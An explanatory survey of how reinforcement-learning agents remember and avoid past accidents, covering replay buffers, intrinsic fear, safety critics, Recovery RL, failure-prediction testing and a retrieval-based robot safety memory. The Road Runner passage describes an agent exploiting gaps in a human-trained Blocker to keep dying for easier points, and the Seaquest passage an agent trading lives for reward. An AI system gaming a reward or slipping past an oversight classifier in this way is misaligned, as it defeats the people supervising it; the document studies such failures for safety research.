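Prioritizing a fall for replay doesn't help once the buffer has deleted it. In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun (2018) added a long-term memory beside the ordinary buffer and compared four rules for filling it. The four rules were to keep the transitions with the largest errors, those with the largest positive or negative returns, a random sample of all transitions so far, or a set chosen to cover the visited states evenly.

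Isele and Cosgun's agent learned to drive through five kinds of simulated road intersection, with 10,000 experiences of each before it moved to the next. It forgot earlier intersections when it had only an ordinary buffer of 1,000 transitions, or when its long-term memory favoured large errors or large returns. It did not forget them when that memory kept a random sample or aimed for even coverage. They argue that a large error marks something the network has not learned, so a memory full of large errors contains little of what the network needs to retain.

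The random sample did best overall, but rare hazards are as rare in it as they were in the agent's experience. After t transitions, a memory that can hold B transitions still contains any given one with probability B/t. If the robot fell 100 times early on and its memory holds a million transitions, on average about ten falls remain after 10 million transitions. After 100 million, the average is one, and there is a 37% chance that none remain.

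Even coverage suits hazards better because it discards the entries with the most close neighbours, so unusual states stay in memory. Isele and Cosgun tested this by training agents on 2,000 experiences of turning right, then 25,000 of crossing a six-lane road. The agent with even coverage remained better at the right turn. The rule depends on a good measure of how similar two states are, which is hard to find for images. Isele and Cosgun suspected that a poor measure explained the rule's weaker results on pictures of handwritten digits.

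Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, instead kept the share of old data in training constant. Their method, CLEAR, usually trains on half new and half replayed experience. It also uses behavioural cloning, a penalty that grows as the network's choices in a replayed situation move away from those it favoured at the time. They tested it on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, which the agent practised in rotation. On the first task, average reward was 18.0 without CLEAR and 31.4 with it, compared with 29.2 for a network trained on that task alone. In a run of 900 million frames, a random sample of 5 million protected old skills almost as well as a store of 450 million.

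CLEAR's behavioural cloning penalty can make dangerous moves harder to unlearn. Just before a recorded fall, the old policy often gave the fatal move a substantial probability, and the penalty discourages the new policy from reducing that probability to zero. The replayed punishment for falling counteracts this, and Rolnick and colleagues gave cloning a small weight, but a version built for safety should probably not clone the moves that led to accidents.

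Any replay method has trouble when the same action has different results at different times. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) criticizes methods like CLEAR on these grounds, since their buffers can hold identical states and actions with different rewards. If somebody builds a ramp over the stairs, the robot's buffer will contain the same step with rewards of both −100 and −1, and a single network will learn a value in between.

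A designer who knows which experiences were unsafe can store them separately. Schaul and colleagues describe an earlier method that kept positive and negative rewards in separate stores and drew a fixed fraction of each batch from each store. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, do the same with safe and unsafe experience for a simulated four-legged robot. They train a separate fall predictor on both buffers, which might otherwise forget old failures as new ones become rare. Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear algorithm is a simple example of the same arrangement.

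### The intrinsic fear algorithm

The agent has two networks. One is an ordinary DQN, and the other is a fear model F, which takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. That number of steps is the fear radius, kᵣ. At each turn, the following happens:

1. The agent picks an action by the ε-greedy rule, observes the result, and stores the transition in an ordinary replay buffer.
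2. If the move caused a catastrophe, the agent copies the last kᵣ states before it into a danger buffer. The earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than kᵣ, all its states count as dangerous.
3. The agent draws a batch from the ordinary buffer and moves the Q-network towards the target y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′). If the episode ended with that move, the target is r − λ.
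4. The agent draws a second batch, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0, and trains the fear model on it.

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty, and Lipton and colleagues raise it gradually from zero at the start of training. Their printed target with the penalty omits the discount factor γ, although their ordinary Q-learning target includes it. The omission is probably a misprint, because without discounting, values would grow without limit in a game that a careful player can continue forever.

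The danger buffer never deletes anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Suppose the fear radius is 5 and the robot falls on its 40th move. The last 5 states go into the danger buffer and the 35 before them go into the safe buffer. After 100 such falls, the danger buffer holds 500 states. Each batch of 32 contains 16 of them, so the fear model trains on each one about once every 31 updates. In the ordinary buffer of a million transitions, a particular fall comes up about once every 31,000 updates.

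By then, the Q-network's own buffer may no longer contain any falls. But whenever training samples a move that took the robot near the stairs, even a harmless one, the penalty λF(s′) lowers that move's value.

Because each training batch contains as many dangerous states as safe ones, F overstates the risk. Suppose one state in a thousand precedes a fall, and a particular square leads to a fall on 1% of visits. An ideal fear model trained on these batches would give that square a score of about 91%, and a square with average risk would score 50%. The scores still rank states correctly, but a designer who reads them as probabilities and sets λ accordingly will make the agent far too cautious.

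### What the penalty can cost

Subtracting fear from the target changes the agent's objective, so it could lead to a worse policy even if training goes perfectly. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Their Theorem 1 assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an optimal policy for the original task is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. Let η(π) be the average reward of a policy π, let π* be that optimal policy, and let π̃ be the best policy for the task with the penalty. Then

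η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The proof starts from the fact that the fear penalty lowers the original best policy's score by at most λε. The policy π̃ is the best policy on the penalised task, so it scores at least as well there as the original best policy. Removing the penalty can only raise π̃'s score.

How useful the theorem is depends on λ. On the Adventure Seeker hill, Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40. If the best player spends 1% of the time in the danger zone, the possible loss is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, where the maximum reward per turn is 1. A player who could have averaged 0.9 might average only 0.5, the same as hovering halfway up the hill. At 2.5%, the possible loss is the entire reward. With the λ of 0.5 they used for Atari games, the possible loss at 1% is at most 0.005. The theorem is therefore informative only when the penalty is mild or the best policy rarely enters the danger zone.

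The theorem also covers only reward and does not limit the number of catastrophes. It applies to the best policy for the penalised task, which a deep network may never find, and it assumes that the fear model flags no states outside the danger zone. A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model and shows that the resulting loss shrinks with more training examples, but the constant in its proof is 3,200. With λ at 40, even a very simple classifier with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 10 would need more than 1.28 million examples before the bound fell below 1.

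### Results in five games

On Adventure Seeker, where the standard DQN kept relapsing, every agent with intrinsic fear and a fear radius of 5 stopped dying within 14 runs of the game. The penalty was so strong that a fear score of 2.5% cancelled the largest reward possible in a turn. The agents still died a few times at first, because the danger buffer is empty until the first catastrophe.

The fear radius strongly affected results in Cart-Pole. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept dropping the pole. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a non-zero score for exactly the five moves before a failure, when it was already too late to keep the pole from falling. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. They settled on a radius of 20, and intrinsic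 fear then far outperformed the standard DQN.

A radius that is too short therefore labels as dangerous only the states that the agent can no longer escape. On the landing, a radius of one step would teach the robot to fear tipping over, but it needs to fear the square before that.

For the three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5. In Asteroids, where the player pilots a ship among rocks, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward and died less often than the standard DQN. The improvement was largest in Freeway, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. The DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. Because the DQN had not learned the game, the Freeway result mostly shows that fear of cars can guide an agent towards a distant reward.

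In Seaquest, a game about shooting fish underwater, reward rose but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to sacrifice lives for points. The algorithm doesn't prevent this, because λ only sets the size of a penalty, which enough reward can outweigh, as with the penalty for falling on the wet landing.

### Why more accidents in the batch may not be enough

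The simpler remedy of sampling catastrophes more often, without labelling the states leading up to them, failed, and that failure is at least as important as these successes. If an agent needs the danger zone, as Lipton and colleagues concluded, prioritised replay and reserved places in the agent's own buffer may not stop it from repeating its accidents.

A plausible explanation is that replaying a fall lowers the value of the last step but not of the states before it, where the agent can still turn back. On the Adventure Seeker hill, the correct values therefore stay high almost to the top and then drop sharply. The network has to place that drop exactly, and a small change in its weights can move it past the edge. The fear penalty lowers the values of states further back, so an error of the same size does less damage.

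The fear model's labels are also more stable than Q-learning targets. Each label records whether a state preceded a catastrophe, which does not change, whereas a Q-learning target depends on the network's own estimate of the next state's value, which may have drifted too.

The timing of the penalty may matter most. If the policy starts to drift back towards the edge, the agent enters the danger zone before it falls. Those moves go into the replay buffer, and training subtracts the penalty from their values. The agent is still exposed to some danger, but it can often turn back before a violation. Without danger labels on the approach, training would treat the same moves as ordinary successes.

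The evidence for these claims is thin. Lipton and colleagues give no figures for the oversampling test and do not say how much more often they sampled the catastrophes. Intrinsic fear also adds an explicit penalty for the catastrophe itself. On Adventure Seeker this penalty was 40 points, while a standard agent that fell lost only its future reward. An agent with the penalty and oversampled falls, but no danger zone, would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of the danger zone, but they report no such test. The Cart-Pole observation is better evidence, because widening the radius from 5 to 20 changes only how early the warning comes. However, it rests on an inspection of good and bad runs, with no failure counts.

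### Over-caution and false alarms

An agent that remembers every accident may keep avoiding states that are now safe. Suppose the robot slips several times beside the stairs and somebody then lays a non-slip mat there. The danger buffer still contains those squares, and the fear model can stay wrong about them for as long as the robot keeps away, like the pessimistic models described earlier. The labels also depend on the policy that produced them. Early in training, the robot may fall from a square that it could later cross safely, but the square stays in the danger buffer.

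Early penalties can make even an ordinary agent too cautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN to cross a small island to a goal without stepping into the water. After its early failures, the network gave low values to nearly every state, including safe ones. The agent then avoided the water but did not reach the goal, moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out.

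One response is to forget on purpose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes "optimistic forgetting", in which an agent drops older data at regular intervals and whenever its return falls to a set minimum. The agent can then retry areas it wrongly judged unsafe, but it may also return to real hazards.

Better labels avoid that trade-off. Ju and colleagues reduce the weight of an unsafe example for every step between it and the accident, because an early state may not have been the cause. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a state five steps before a fall counts for 59% of a full example, and one twenty steps before counts for 12%. Reducing the weight this way makes a wide radius less risky. To limit false alarms, *Self-ReSET*, the method for language models that reason step by step, uses a separate classifier to mark each position in the reasoning as safe or unsafe,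 and treats a chain as a failure only after two unsafe marks in a row. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of positions at random, a harmless chain of 1,000 positions would contain about ten false marks but have only a one-in-ten chance of two in a row. Real classifier errors tend to cluster, so the benefit is probably smaller.

An agent can also limit its caution to states that resemble past accidents. In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), the agent stores compressed descriptions of unsafe observations and compares each new observation with a sample of them. If the state seems safe, the agent acts freely. Otherwise, a second check replaces the proposed action if it appears unsafe.

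### Telling the agent how close danger is

Mani and colleagues replaced the fear penalty with information about danger in the agent's input. On the island, the DQN received the true distance to the nearest water. The agent then gave low values only to the risky squares, explored more of the island and learned the best route.

An agent doesn't normally know this distance, so their method, SRPL, learns to estimate it. After each episode, SRPL labels every state with the number of steps that remained before an unsafe event, or the maximum of the range if none occurred. A network called the steps-to-cost model learns to predict these labels as probabilities, for example a 60% chance that the nearest unsafe event is one step away and a 30% chance that it is two steps away. The agent receives these probabilities along with its normal observations and learns how to use them from its ordinary reward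 and cost signals.

A full distribution gives the agent more information than a single fear score. When Mani and colleagues gave the agent only the expected likelihood of an unsafe event under its current policy, performance did not improve. The base algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), already estimated something similar. Performance improved when the agent received a full distribution learned from the current policy's data, and improved further when that data also came from past policies.

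They added SRPL to four existing algorithms for safe reinforcement learning and counted unsafe events over the whole of training. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. In another, a simulated car incurred a cost for each collision. The figures are averages:

| Base algorithm | Pen drops, without SRPL | Pen drops, with SRPL | Driving cost, without SRPL | Driving cost, with SRPL |
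|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 | 5,311 | 2,471 | 2,001 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 | 6,316 | 10,170 | 8,682 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 2,966 | 2,889 |

Pen drops fell by 20% to 31%. The driving results are less even, and CRPO's 3% improvement is well within the variation between runs. But CRPO's success rate at driving also rose from 22% to 53%, so the agent did not stay safe by standing still. CPO's success rate rose from 9% to 47%.

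The gains were smaller in two navigation tasks from Safety Gym. In the first, CPO's cost fell from 1.61 to 1.49 per hundred steps, or about 7%. Mani and colleagues report this drop as 19.67% in a comparison of sensors. Their percentages for the other two sensors are also at least twice what the accompanying rates imply, which is 13% for depth images and 15% for colour images.

SRPL has a shorter memory than the danger buffer. When the base algorithm is on-policy, as all four in the table are, SRPL's buffer discards samples from older policies to keep the data relevant to the current one. This limits outdated warnings but also removes records of old accidents, and the experiments did not test whether agents later repeated those accidents.

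The model can also help an agent learn a new task. Mani and colleagues trained it on a task with buttons to press and hazards to avoid, then transferred it to an agent that had to reach a goal among similar hazards. When they kept training the model on the new task, the agent met its cost limit sooner than one that started from scratch and performed as well in the end. When they froze the model, the agent still learned faster at first but finished with a worse policy, because the hazards were distributed differently in the two tasks.

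Like a short fear radius, the method can miss dangers that are many steps away. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. Once the agent enters, it cannot avoid that state, but the model rates the entrance as safe. The steps-to-cost model also starts untrained and learns only from unsafe events that the agent has already caused. In the pen task, the safest combination still dropped the pen 4,626 times during training. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a physical robot would need some knowledge of what is unsafe before its first attempt.

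## Learning from accidents recorded by others

A robot can learn something about hazards before its first attempt from records of earlier accidents. The records may come from people, other robots or an earlier version of the same agent, and any number of later agents can learn from the same set.

### The safety critic

Unlike a fear model, a safety critic scores a state and an action together and has no fixed limit on how many steps ahead it looks. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it as

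Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s is already a violation and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the next states s′ and the actions a′ that the agent's policy would choose there. The discount rate γ for risk is separate from the one for reward. If s is a violation, the risk is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the risk is the discounted average risk at the next step.

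Suppose a robot walks from an approach square to a wet square at the top of the stairs, where it slips half the time and otherwise gets clear for good. With γ at 0.8, the values follow backwards from the fall:

| State | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen | c = 1 | 1 |
| Wet square | 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) | 0.4 |
| Approach square | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |

The true chance of a fall is 50% from both squares, so the discounted figure is better treated as a warning level than as a probability. In one of their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a γ of 0.8 and treated any action above 0.3 as too risky, which would stop this robot on the approach square. For a maze, they used a γ of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15. The two squares would then score 0.25 and 0.125, so only the wet square would trigger a warning. A certain fall triggers a warning five steps ahead with the first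 settings but only two steps ahead with the maze settings, so a low γ has the same weakness as a short fear radius. A very high γ spreads the warning over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

A safety critic can also combine records from different robots. Suppose one robot walks safely from the approach square across the wet one, and another starts to slip on the wet square and falls. A fear model would label the first robot's log safe. The critic raises its risk estimate for the approach square because that square leads to one where another robot slipped. However, each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, so an error near the accident spreads to earlier states, as in ordinary Q-learning.

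### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues collected their records by causing accidents on purpose. In the navigation tasks, they started the agent in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In two tasks where a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling any blocks, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. The records didn't need to show anyone completing the task.

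| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Physical surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

The critic and a recovery policy both train on these records before the agent takes its first step. The recovery policy is trained only to minimize the critic's risk score, and a separate task policy is trained only to maximize reward. At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning from what happens next.

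The handover can prevent the task policy from learning what its own proposals lead to. Suppose the task policy proposes a step onto the wet square and the recovery policy steps back instead. If the replay buffer stores the step back, the task policy may go on proposing the unsafe step. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the actual result, as if the step onto the wet square had moved the robot backwards. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

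They measured success by dividing the number of completed tasks by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. In simulation, this ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The physical robot was a da Vinci surgical system that had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. There, the ratio was 3 times that of the next best method, but the comparison included only two other methods, with three runs of each.

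The ratio leaves out the violations in the table because counting starts when the agent begins its own training. In Navigation 1, the agent hit almost nothing during training, but the researchers had already recorded 455 transitions with violations. Most of the competing methods had a critic trained on the same records, so the comparison with them is fair. An unconstrained agent, one of the two competitors on the surgical robot, had no such records.

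For a single robot, the deliberate collisions may do more harm than they prevent. They are easier to justify if a hundred robots use the same data, or if the researchers can stage them at low speed, with soft obstacles and someone standing by. The method may also need less data than the table suggests. On the block task, performance stayed good with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000. If those contained the same proportion of violations, about 18 violations were enough. Leaving out the records altogether hurt performance badly, much more than switching off learning after the initial training did.

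The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the maze and the simpler block task, the recovery policy was already in control during more than 80% of them. The critic had detected the danger, perhaps too late, and the recovery policy couldn't escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could trigger a call to a human supervisor in such cases. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was in control during none of the violations. The critic there estimated risk from small camera images and didn't detect any of those collisions in advance, so it wouldn't have triggered a call to a supervisor.

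### When the record shows someone else's behaviour

A critic trained on another agent's accidents partly measures how badly that agent behaved. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to be Safe* that if the data include a random, reckless agent, even a cautious action can look unsafe because risky actions followed it. In the example, the approach square has a risk score of 0.32 only because the robot walks on, and the risk would be zero for a robot that turned back there.

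SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) starts with practice on an easier task where failures are tolerable. There, it trains a critic to estimate how risky each action is. The critic learns from episodes in which it was already blocking the riskiest actions, so the data resemble the behaviour of a careful agent. During practice, the agent prefers actions just below the risk threshold, which helps the critic learn where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies. The agent then moves to the real task, where it samples several actions, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one rather than switching to a separate recovery policy.

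All the tests were in simulation. An agent that could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round them had a fall rate of 1%. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4, and fell about 5% of the time while learning. A standard agent with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often, which suggests that the critic reduced falls. In a third task, turning a cube with a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the standard agent turned it better.

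These rates exclude failures during practice. Srinivasan and colleagues' proof of safety also assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. A robot walking faster than it ever has will probably violate that assumption, though the experiments did not rely on the assumption.

Where the data have gaps, a critic's estimate is a guess, and a guess that is too low can cause an accident. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make the critic err towards caution by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

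α · ( average risk of recorded actions − average risk of actions the policy would choose )

Training reduces this term by lowering the first average and raising the second. An action that the policy favours but that is missing from the records therefore gets a high risk score. Castellano and colleagues' barrier function does the reverse and treats everything as safe until damage occurs. As in SQRL, the agent draws another action whenever the first is too risky.

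Across five simulated tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved that if the permitted failure rate tightens over time in the right way, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the limit on failures doubles when training is four times as long.

Older records can seed this critic, but in the main experiments the agent learned from its own failures. It had quite a few failures even with the permitted probability of failure set to zero, because an untrained network can't reliably overestimate a danger it has no data on. Average failures fell below the limit only after about 500 episodes. This kind of caution helps once there are some accidents to learn from, so records are still needed.

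### Failures of earlier versions

An agent's own early training is often the easiest place to find accidents. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used accidents from early training to test the finished agent. Testing at random takes a long time when failures are rare. If a car company can accept at most one crash per 100 million miles, it needs at least that many test miles to be reasonably confident that the car meets the limit. In one of their simulations, a humanoid figure trained for 300,000 episodes to stay standing, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's entire training.

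Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict when an agent would fail, using episodes from weaker versions of the same agent, which had fallen far more often. The network's inputs were the starting position and the stage of training the agent had reached. To test the final agent, they drew many starting positions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The network doesn't have to estimate accurately how often the final agent fails, as long as it ranks the starting positions roughly correctly by risk.

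The figures below are the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents in each task:

| Task | Random testing | Learned predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

They also tried a plain memory of accidents, rerunning every starting position that had led to a failure in training, the most recent first. On the humanoid, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, which was about 11 times as efficient as random testing. Using a model that generalised from past failures was about 300 times as efficient as rerunning them, which is one of the clearest measurements of what a model adds to a memory.

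The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails. If testers run a starting position 100 times as often as it would naturally occur, they count each failure there as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate stays correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as it never gives a position a risk of zero, because that position would never be tested and its failures would be missing from the total.

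The approach assumes that the failures of earlier agents are related to those of the final agent. But an early agent may fall because it can't balance, while the final agent may fall during a fast turn that early agents couldn't attempt. A predictor trained on early agents would then send testers to the wrong positions, and finding no failures there would be weak evidence that the final agent is safe. The recorded falls were a by-product of training and harmed nobody because they happened in a simulator. A company training physical robots would have to pay for each fall, although the test would then add little to the cost.

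### Dead ends in medical records

In medicine, patients faced the original risk. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to look for dead ends, which are conditions from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. A dead end is irrecoverable, like the tipping robot's state, but researchers may not recreate it to check that it is.

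Fatemi and colleagues aimed to identify treatments to avoid, which requires less from the data than finding the best treatment. Their rule, treatment security, is that a policy should avoid a treatment with a probability proportional to its chance of leading to a dead end. They used one network to turn each patient's history into a description of the patient's state, and two more to discover and confirm dead ends. They found that dead ends occur in the data and that the treatments doctors gave sometimes differed from the secure ones.

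That difference doesn't show that the secure treatments would have saved anyone. A record contains only the result of the treatment the patient received, not what the alternatives would have done. If every patient in a certain condition got similar care and died, the condition may have been hopeless, or the care may have been wrong. Doctors also tend to give the most aggressive treatments to the sickest patients, so a treatment can look dangerous because of who received it. More records of the same kind of care would not settle either question.

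### Recording the action before the accident

Records can also come from accidents that someone prevented. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier, the Blocker, to block catastrophic actions in Atari games, using about four and a half hours of a person's decisions in each game. At first it stopped any action with even a small predicted risk. The researchers then raised its threshold until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game.

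In Pong, about 120 labelled catastrophes were enough for the Blocker to stop every later attempt. It also worked for agents it had never observed, including a Double DQN and an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. An agent can forget what its own network has learned, as happened in Pong, but further training of the agent doesn't change the Blocker because the two are separate.

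Road Runner, in which the player runs from a coyote, was harder. Saunders and colleagues counted each death on the first level as a catastrophe. Agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of this level, where points are easier to earn than on the next. An early Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there to be caught. The Blocker did not stop this, probably because few of its training images looked similar.

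The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the 20,000 in the training set. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected set reduced deaths from about 2,000 per million frames to about 100, compared with 5,000 for an agent without oversight. The agent could gain points from any gap in the Blocker's training, so trying to score more also led it towards situations unlike the recorded ones. A fixed set of accident records is least effective against such an agent.

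Nobody has to suffer an accident for these records, but somebody has to watch. Saunders and colleagues calculate the time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Collecting 120 examples in Pong took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the strip, it tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. Clumsy agents are therefore the most useful to watch, although their mistakes may differ from those of a skilled one. The method also requires catastrophes that a person can recognise and prevent at the last moment. On the landing, an overseer could stop the robot at the top of the stairs but could do nothing once it had begun to tip.

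### Retrieving past accidents

The methods described so far all train a network on the records. An agent built on a language model can instead look up relevant accidents each time it acts. *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, presents such a system. A language model turns instructions into commands for a robot, and the system checks each command against a memory of past violations before the robot carries it out.

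The memory has an episodic part, which stores individual incidents, and a semantic part, which stores general rules drawn from them. Each incident includes the command, the scene, the resulting harm and the time. One rule, with a confidence of 0.92, is to block commands that push fragile objects. To compare a new command and scene with the stored incidents, the system uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, and also matches the objects and relations in the two scenes. In one example, a command to push a glass vase matched an earlier breakage with a score of 0.91. The system blocked the command and prompted the language model again, and the model produced a command to go around the vase.

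Zhao and colleagues tested this with a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in 50 scenarios. The memory began with 10 recorded violations.

| Method | Safety rate | Task success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Memory of violations | 94% | 97% | 3% |

The memory was safer than the fixed rules and interfered less with the agent's tasks. Over 200 interactions, it accumulated 78 incidents and condensed them into 12 rules. However, the test used only 50 scenarios, and the result depends heavily on how closely they resembled the 10 initial violations. A 6% rate of unsafe behaviour would also be far too high if the accidents were more serious than a broken vase.

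Retrieval doesn't change the language model's weights. A single incident can therefore take effect immediately, without the repeated training a network may need, and later training can't erase the record. People can read an entry, copy it to another robot, or delete it when the hazard is gone, which is much simpler than retraining a fear model.

The protection now depends on finding the relevant record when it is needed. If the robot describes a glass vase as a "container", or sees it from an unusual angle, the match may fall below the threshold and the stored accident has no effect. A looser threshold brings back the false alarms, such as stopping the robot from pushing a plastic vase. Comparing single commands also suits immediate harms better than delayed ones. If a robot sets a vase near the edge of a table and bumps the table ten minutes later, each command looks harmless on its own,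 and a record of only the second would miss the cause.

Someone also has to supply the first incidents for the agent's memory. Breaking ten vases does little harm, and emulated tools can provide some incidents without real damage. But organisations tend to record accidents that were visible and had an obvious cause, and near misses often go unreported. A memory filled from such reports will contain many records of broken objects and few of near misses, such as a robot blocking a fire exit when nobody needed it.

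## Predicting a hazard a few steps ahead

Designers can often say in advance which states are unsafe, which makes them less dependent on records of accidents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) gives the examples of a robot colliding with itself, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. An agent without a model usually cannot use the designer's description of unsafe states until it has reached one and received the penalty. With a dynamics model, it can predict where its actions lead and check each predicted state against that description, so it can avoid a collision even if none has happened before.

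The model only has to learn how things move, and it can learn much of that from harmless experience. For example, data from a car braking many times on an empty road can be used to predict that it cannot stop before a wall.

### Braking in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and full braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 3 seconds and 22.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead and the agent controls only the speed, the car is already in an irrecoverable state, because it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the agent has half a second to start braking.

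An agent that looks only one step ahead would detect the collision far too late. Thomas and colleagues, who use a similar example, observe that the agent never needs to look further ahead than the car's stopping time. At ten predictions per second, a three-second stop requires looking 30 steps ahead. A short look-ahead also limits the errors that accumulate when a model's predictions become the inputs for its next ones.

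This observation motivates the assumption that there is some number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches an unsafe state within H* steps. The designer specifies the unsafe states but not the irrecoverable ones, since identifying those would require knowing how actions change the system's state.

H* is about 30 steps for the car, but it can be much larger for slower hazards. A robot that has driven too far from its charger may keep going for an hour before it stops somewhere dangerous, which is 36,000 steps at the same rate. No current model predicts that far step by step with useful accuracy, so the method suits falls and collisions much better than slow failures.

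### How large the penalty must be

Thomas and colleagues developed Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). In its theory, every unsafe state is absorbing, so the agent stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. In practice, the episode ends, and the agent assigns the unsafe state a value of −C/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of those rewards.

To find how large C must be, they compare the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. An unsafe action is one that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. It can earn at most the maximum reward r_max for H* steps, followed by −C forever, which adds up to

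[ r_max (1 − γ^H*) − C γ^H* ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the agent in a state from which it can avoid harm indefinitely. Even if it receives the minimum reward r_min at every step, it earns r_min / (1 − γ). Requiring the first quantity to be smaller than the second and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the per-step penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if H* is 10, about 1.73 if H* is 100, and about 151 if H* is 500. In ten steps, a reckless agent can collect at most 9.6 points after discounting, and a penalty of 0.11 per step from then on is just enough to cancel them. In a hundred steps it can collect up to 63 points, and discounting also makes the later penalty count for less.

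On the wet landing, the designer had to know how often the robot slips to choose a penalty. This formula requires only the range of rewards, the discount rate and H*. It doesn't need the slip rate because it assumes a deterministic world, where an action either leads to harm or doesn't, so it doesn't cover a step with a 1% chance of a slip.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes but do not test it. They forbid an action if the probability of eventual harm is at least p even under the best later behaviour, and they assume that harm then follows within H steps with probability at least q. They note that q cannot exceed p. But under that limit, with rewards between 0 and 1, no value of C meets their conditions. Raising C lowers their minimum return for a permitted action faster than their maximum return for a forbidden one, and the printed solution divides by a negative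 quantity.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty that does allow for chance, in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. Apart from a minimum size, it is

penalty = (r_max − r_min) · D / K

D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that eventually finishes. K measures how much control the agent has. It is the smallest difference between two policies in the chance of ending safely. If the reward range is 1 and D is 50, the penalty is 50 in a deterministic world, where K is 1, and 500 if K is 0.1.

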